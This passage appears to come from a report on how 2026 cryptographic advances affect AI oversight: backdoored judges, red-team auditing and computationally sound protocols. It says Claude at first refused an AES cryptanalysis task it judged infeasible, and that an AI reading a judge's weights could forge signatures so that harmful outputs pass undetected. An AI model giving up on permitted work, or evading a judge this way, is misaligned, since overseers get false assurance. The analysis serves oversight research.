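For problems whose solution must be connected, a natural encoding uses on the order of n log n variables, so the new bounds give no improvement. Similarly, the refutation rules out exponential security for one-way functions that a circuit of about n gates can compute, but leaves the question largely open for functions that need noticeably larger circuits.

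Researchers disproved related conjectures in the same few weeks. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero, takes essentially n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved it in about n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

### Elliptic curves and HAWK

The refutation of ETH soon affected cryptography. Many digital signatures rely on elliptic curves, whose points can be added. Adding a point to itself k times is easy even for enormous k, but recovering k from the result, the discrete logarithm problem, takes about 2^128 steps by the standard methods on a good 256-bit curve. In late October, according to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a group in Bochum that included Akshima and Kiltz published a subexponential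 algorithm for this problem that runs on ordinary computers. The algorithm builds on the refutation. Knowing that it is subexponential is not enough to work out how many steps an attack on a 256-bit curve would take.

Guan and colleagues cite both results as reasons for caution. They question whether scalable oversight should depend on cryptographic assumptions when AI is putting them under increasing scrutiny. Their rewinding protocol does not require such assumptions.

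The attack on HAWK is closer to a practical break. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but not whether anyone could find one. The attack still takes exponential time, but it halves the effective key size, so HAWK's keys would have to double in length to restore the original security. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack.

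Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for its models. The researcher who guided the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. One of the AI agents rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work.

The same model also improved an attack on a weakened version of the cipher AES, which uses 7 of the usual 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack needs 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody could carry it out. At first Claude refused to work on the problem because it considered progress impossible, and it needed repeated encouragement. A report from those first runs would have made AES look stronger than it is, because Claude had given up.

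An attacker can often succeed without breaking the hardness assumption. *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026) reports that AI agents found failures in eight published constructions, all in how the construction used its assumption. One commitment scheme, which should bind its user to a single message, could be opened to any message. Red teams could look for similar mistakes in planted backdoors, since whoever plants one may also implement sound cryptography badly.

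### Structured and unstructured lattices

The strongest white-box backdoors depend on lattice problems, so a result Anthropic published on 30 November matters more to them than HAWK does. The result is a quantum algorithm for module lattices, whose extra algebraic structure makes cryptography faster. NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use these lattices. Both rely on versions of learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small random error.

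For a fixed number of structured components of size n, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, which is quasi-polynomial. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, shows that this implies little for real keys. The group estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version of ML-KEM. ML-KEM uses n = 256, and although 256^(log₂ 256) is only 2^64, the formula hides large constants in the exponent. The standards also reach higher security by adding components rather than increasing n, so they do not grow in the way that favours the attack.

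*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises users of the standards to change nothing for now, though the strength of the standards' keys needs reassessing. CIRG expects the attack to improve and recommends systems that can quickly switch from one scheme to another.

The new algorithm works only on structured lattices, so it does not apply to the problems behind the Fourier-feature backdoor. That backdoor stays hidden as long as those problems are hard on at least some lattices. The hidden collisions of Bogdanov and colleagues also depend on worst-case problems for general lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured systems, quantum or otherwise, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. Someone who used structured lattices to save space would have less assurance that their backdoor would stay hidden.

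Algorithms for unstructured lattice problems have also improved somewhat. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves unstructured learning with errors in 2^(Θ(n/ln ln n)) steps for certain combinations of error size and modulus, the number at which the arithmetic wraps around. The divisor ln ln n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 at n = 1,000 to only about 3 at n = 1 billion. The result also doesn't cover a modulus polynomial in n with errors of at least about √n, the combination used in the classic proof that learning with errors is as hard as worst-case lattice problems.

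The refutation of ETH leads to conditional attacks on structured versions of Learning with Errors. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which ChatGPT wrote with extensive prompting from Nigel Smart, derives one for ordinary computers but does not claim that it is practical. The underlying algorithm would start to give an advantage only at astronomically large input sizes.

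### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It referred to discoveries by AI companies that affect some cryptographic systems in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public.

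Outsiders have had to guess which systems are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The NSA told operators to look for these curves, but it still accepts a 384-bit curve and RSA as temporary solutions. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in building quantum ones. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified the same 384-bit curve and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits.

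Reports conflict on whether the discovery affects RSA. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who was briefed on the discovery, told people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, cites the Financial Times for the view that RSA is not affected. Wang also suspects that the NSA had known of the weakness for years. That is speculation, but it points to a real limit of hardness assumptions, which is that the public can observe only that nobody has published an attack.

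### Where each assumption stands

Signatures are the most secure foundation for a planter because they can be built from any one-way function. If HAWK or an elliptic-curve scheme fails, the planter can switch to another, such as one based only on hash functions. The planter has fewer options for program obfuscation. A well-known 2020 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai relies partly on pairings, an operation on special elliptic curves, and assumes that attacks on them take at least 2^(n^ε) steps for some ε > 0. A slightly subexponential attack would still satisfy that assumption, but a much faster one might not.

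| Assumption | What it supports | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One-way functions exist | The signature backdoor in general | Unproved; the fall of ETH rules out only exponential security for functions with very small circuits |
| Particular signature schemes are unforgeable | Working versions of that backdoor; signed answers from an oracle | HAWK's effective key size has halved; 256-bit elliptic curves are in doubt; ML-DSA has no practical break |
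| Factoring is hard | The RSA-2048 trigger; the false argument that RSA-2048 is prime | Unproved; the NSA accepts RSA as a stopgap; a large quantum computer would break it |
| Learning with errors and related lattice problems are hard | The Fourier-feature backdoor; hidden collisions in deep networks | Structured lattices have a quasi-polynomial quantum attack that is far from practical; it does not extend to unstructured ones |
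| Sparse principal component analysis and planted clique are hard | The ReLU backdoor; the guarantee for noisy image classifiers | Unproved; the refuted low-degree conjecture was a general argument for hardness, but its fall gave no faster algorithm for planted clique |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation exists | Backdoors in obfuscated networks; the proof that no efficient defence covers all circuits | Unproved; one leading construction depends partly on elliptic-curve pairings |
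| Hash collisions are infeasible to find | Computationally sound oversight protocols | Unproved; older functions such as SHA-1 have failed |

### Goldwasser's case for more cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped prove the undetectable-backdoor theorems, does not think the foundations of cryptography are crumbling. She welcomes the new attacks as a way to learn what breaking a system requires (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She thinks confidence should come from systems that withstand scrutiny and adapt to new discoveries, not from an absence of attacks. She supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because adversaries could make the same discoveries. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, and the article discloses this.

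Her argument suits systems whose owners can replace a weakened part. A company that uses a computationally sound protocol can switch to a stronger hash function. Someone who plants a backdoor usually can't replace its public key, which is fixed in the model's weights once the customer has them. A judge delivered in 2026 with a 256-bit elliptic-curve key will still contain that key in 2030, whatever attacks exist by then. In later models, planters can use stronger cryptography, just as everyone else can. If HAWK's keys are too short, a planter can double their length. Only a polynomial-time attack would make larger keys a losing strategy in the long run.

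### Who gains from better algorithms

Suppose a company's judge contains a signature backdoor, and both the red team and the deployed AI can read the judge's weights. The red team can run up to 2^50 steps of computation and the AI can run up to 2^60. Neither has the private key.

If forging a signature takes 2^64 steps, neither the AI nor the red team can do it, and the measured error of 2% is accurate. If a new algorithm reduces this to 2^55 steps, the AI can forge signatures and get every harmful submission accepted, but the red team can't, so it still measures 2%. If forging takes only 2^38 steps, the red team can do it too. It then measures an error of 100%, and the company discards the judge.

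Better algorithms therefore help the prover while only the prover has enough compute to run the attack, and help the tester once the tester does too. The work needed to attack HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38 in one step, which would have skipped the range where only the prover could run the attack, but only for people who knew about it. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and the public in late July. In the weeks between, an auditor who didn't know about the attack would still have needed 2^64 work.

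The effect also depends on what each side already has:

- A prover that holds the private key gains nothing from a better algorithm, since it could already cheat every time. Only the tester can gain.
- A tester that can only query the judge gains almost nothing, because it never sees the public key. A prover that can read the weights may still gain.
- In a computationally sound protocol without a backdoor, a prover that can find hash collisions or forge an oracle's signatures can get false claims accepted. The tester gains only the ability to discover this first.
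- In a statistically sound protocol, neither side gains, because the bound already covers provers with unlimited computation.

In debate, a better factoring algorithm would let the honest debater find the false step in the argument about RSA-2048, but the dishonest debater could respond by using a longer number.

A developer's own red team is in the best position if it has the developer's strongest model, its unpublished attacks and more computing power than the deployed AI can use. Outside auditors are worse off. Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This sensibly protects the public, but an auditor who asks such a model to break a suspicious signature check may get a refusal, as Philipp did. Unless the auditor can get an exemption, the audit may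 again find nothing because no search took place.
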